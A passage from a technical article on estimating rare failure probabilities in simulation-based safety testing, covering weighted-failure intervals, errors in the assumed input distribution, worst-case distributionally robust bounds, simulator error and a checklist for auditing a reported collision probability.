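Bai and Lam point out that it is circular to justify the normal interval by observing 30 failures and concluding that nμ must be near 30, because that conclusion relies on the same kind of approximation. To see how much this matters, they derive two other valid intervals, which are too wide for practical use but easier to analyse. The normal upper limit approaches a valid one as failures accumulate. Relative to the estimate, the gap between the two limits shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of failures, while the interval's width shrinks only as 1/√k. They also cover the case where the tester keeps going until a set number of failures has occurred. The number of runs is then random, so the exact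 interval has a different formula, and the tester should fix the stopping rule in advance.

Weighted failures are harder to handle. Chen and colleagues at Waymo select short segments of recorded driving, simulate them with new software, and send some of the events to human reviewers. Machine learning models set the selection probabilities. An event that had probability π of passing both selections counts as 1/π events. To compute an interval, they multiply each observed weight by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, sum the results, and repeat this many times to get a spread. For the upper limit, they add one imaginary event with weight w* to represent what the sample might have missed.

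With no observed events, the 95% upper limit is 3.0 × w*. In crude Monte Carlo, each failure adds 1/n to the estimate, so this limit reduces to the 3/n rule. In the Waymo case, the event with the large weight raised the upper end of the 90% interval from 472 to 2,060. An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples only the observed events, gave an upper end of 1,372. In simulated tests with very few events, the bootstrap's intervals missed the true value almost every time.

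The result depends heavily on w*. Suppose the two-sided example uses a defensive mixture with a 10% nominal share. No likelihood ratio can then exceed 10, so an unseen failure could add as much as 10/10,000 to the estimate. Using this maximum as w* gives an upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻³, which is valid but a hundred times the reported estimate. Using the largest observed weight instead gives a limit close to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, below the true value of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues consider the theoretical maximum too loose to be useful and recommend a value based on the observed weights and a model of the selection probabilities. With that choice, the interval can be too narrow when sampling concentrates too strongly on the events the models expect. In some tests with a misjudged model, nominal 90% intervals missed the true value more than 35% of the time.

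### A wrong nominal distribution

Everything so far concerns the accuracy of the estimate of μ for a given nominal distribution p. An error in p can easily change the estimate by more. Suppose a system fails when a Gaussian sensor error exceeds five standard deviations, so that μ is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the true standard deviation is 5% larger than the tester assumed, the threshold is only 4.76 true standard deviations from the mean and the failure probability is 9.6 × 10⁻⁷, more than three times as high. An error of this size would be ordinary, since a standard deviation estimated from 200 measurements has a standard error of about 5%.

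The shape of the tail can matter more. If one reading in a thousand comes from a Gaussian three times as wide, μ rises to about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than 160 times the original value. In 10,000 readings, about two of these wider errors would exceed four of the original standard deviations in either direction, and a tester might well dismiss them as glitches.

*Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. For data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a fitted Gaussian puts the probability of exceeding 16.3 at about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶. A generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, gives a probability about a thousand times higher when fitted to the same data. Extreme value theory offers a principled way to fit such tails, but it does not reliably reduce the number of samples needed.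 For probabilities of about one in a million or more, the paper found that counting exceedances could need fewer samples than fitting a tail. In one test where the true distribution was not exactly generalized Pareto, more than a billion samples did not bring the fitted estimate of a one-in-a-million probability within 10% of the truth.

With importance sampling, the tester can check how much the estimate depends on p without running new simulations. The tester replaces p with a plausible alternative p′ and recomputes the estimate from the same failing runs, using weights p′(x)/q(x). The ESS of the new weights shows whether a few runs now dominate the estimate. If p′ has heavier tails than p, however, some failures that the original proposal q never reached may become likely.

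### The worst case over nearby distributions

A tester can report the highest failure probability among all distributions close to p, instead of trying a few alternatives. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) provides an efficient way to estimate this probability over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance δ of p. If two distributions are pictured as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest root-mean-square distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other.

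The worst distribution moves probability into the failure set from the safe scenarios closest to it, since those cost the least to move. Let d(x) be the distance from scenario x to the failure set. The calculation has two steps:

1. Find the distance u at which moving every safe scenario within u of the failure set uses up the allowance, so that the average of d(x)² under p, counting only scenarios with d(x) ≤ u, equals δ².
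2. Calculate the probability under p that a scenario lies in the failure set or within u of it. This is the worst-case failure probability.

Both steps involve rare events, so the method uses importance sampling and draws one sample for both. For a Gaussian p and a convex failure set, the relative error of an estimate from a fixed-size sample falls towards zero as failures become rarer.

In a test with two inputs and δ = 0.001, the failure set was a wedge whose tip lay r standard deviations from the mean. The nominal probabilities in this table come from a direct calculation:

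| r | Nominal μ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.40 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.40 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.31 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ |

At r = 5, the worst case is about 360 times the nominal value. The gap grows with r because moving a small probability m from the centre to the failure set uses about m·r² of the allowance, so m can always be about δ²/r². The worst case therefore falls no faster than δ²/r², while the nominal probability falls exponentially.

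This makes the result very sensitive to δ, which the tester must choose. For the sensor that fails at five standard deviations, a radius of 0.05 is just enough to include the Gaussian that is 5% wider. The failure probability under that Gaussian is 9.6 × 10⁻⁷, but the worst case within the same radius is about 9 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a thousand times higher, because the radius also includes distributions that put extra probability on failures. For very rare failures, the method is therefore more useful for showing how strongly μ depends on p than for producing a figure for a safety case. It also requires a convex failure set, which a system with several separate failure modes doesn't have.

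### A wrong simulator

A simulator can be wrong in two ways. Some simulated failures would not happen in reality, and some real failures never happen in simulation. If v is the share of simulated failures that are genuine and m is the chance of a real failure in a scenario that the simulator calls safe, the real failure probability is about

vμ + m

The tester can estimate v by examining a sample of the simulated failures. Waymo's reviewers do this when they reject unrealistic events, such as a simulated car staying stuck behind a stopped vehicle that a human driver would have gone round.

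m is much harder to estimate. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁶ would take about 3 million real tests without a failure, while a few hundred paired tests can only show that it is below about one in a hundred. A simulator that gives the planning software the exact positions of other cars can't produce a perception failure, so every real perception failure adds to m.

### Auditing a claim

Suppose a developer reports a "collision probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, relative error 4%" from 20,000 importance sampling runs of a 400-metre motorway scenario. A reviewer could ask for the following:

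1. The meaning of both numbers. A probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per 400 metres is about one collision in 1.2 million miles, while the same figure per mile would be one in 5 million. If 4% is the standard error, the 95% interval extends about 8% each way.
2. The weights of the failing runs. A standard error of 4% from 20,000 runs implies an ESS of about 600, with no run contributing much more than 4% of the total. If the ESS is only 30, the error is about 18%.
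3. The runs used to choose the proposal. If the developer tuned it on the same 20,000 runs, the stated error is probably too small, and the estimate needs a fresh sample.
4. Ten repetitions from scratch, with a list of the failures in each. If the estimates vary by 50%, so does the error of a single one. If one repetition finds a new kind of collision, the proposal must cover it before the estimate means much.
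5. An estimate from a method with a different score. If this gives 6 × 10⁻⁷ with a small error, the original sampler has probably missed about two thirds of the failure probability.
6. Crude Monte Carlo runs. A million without a collision limit the total to 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 15 times the claim. Ruling out missed failures as large as the claim itself would take 15 million.
7. The result for a planted failure. If the method missed it, the claim covers only the kinds of collision already found.
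8. The data behind the noise and traffic models, and the estimate recomputed for other plausible fits. If one Gaussian sensor error causes the collisions, making it 5% wider raises the estimate to about 7 × 10⁻⁷, a far larger change than the stated 4%.
9. Real tests of scenarios that the simulator calls safe. If 5,000 such tests produce no collision, the chance of a real collision in these scenarios could still be as high as 6 × 10⁻⁴.

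Suppose the weights and repetitions are sound, the second method agrees, and the developer has a million crude runs without a collision. The reviewer could then accept that the known kinds of collision have a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ under the stated models, and that the total collision probability in simulation is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. The real probability could still be higher than either figure.
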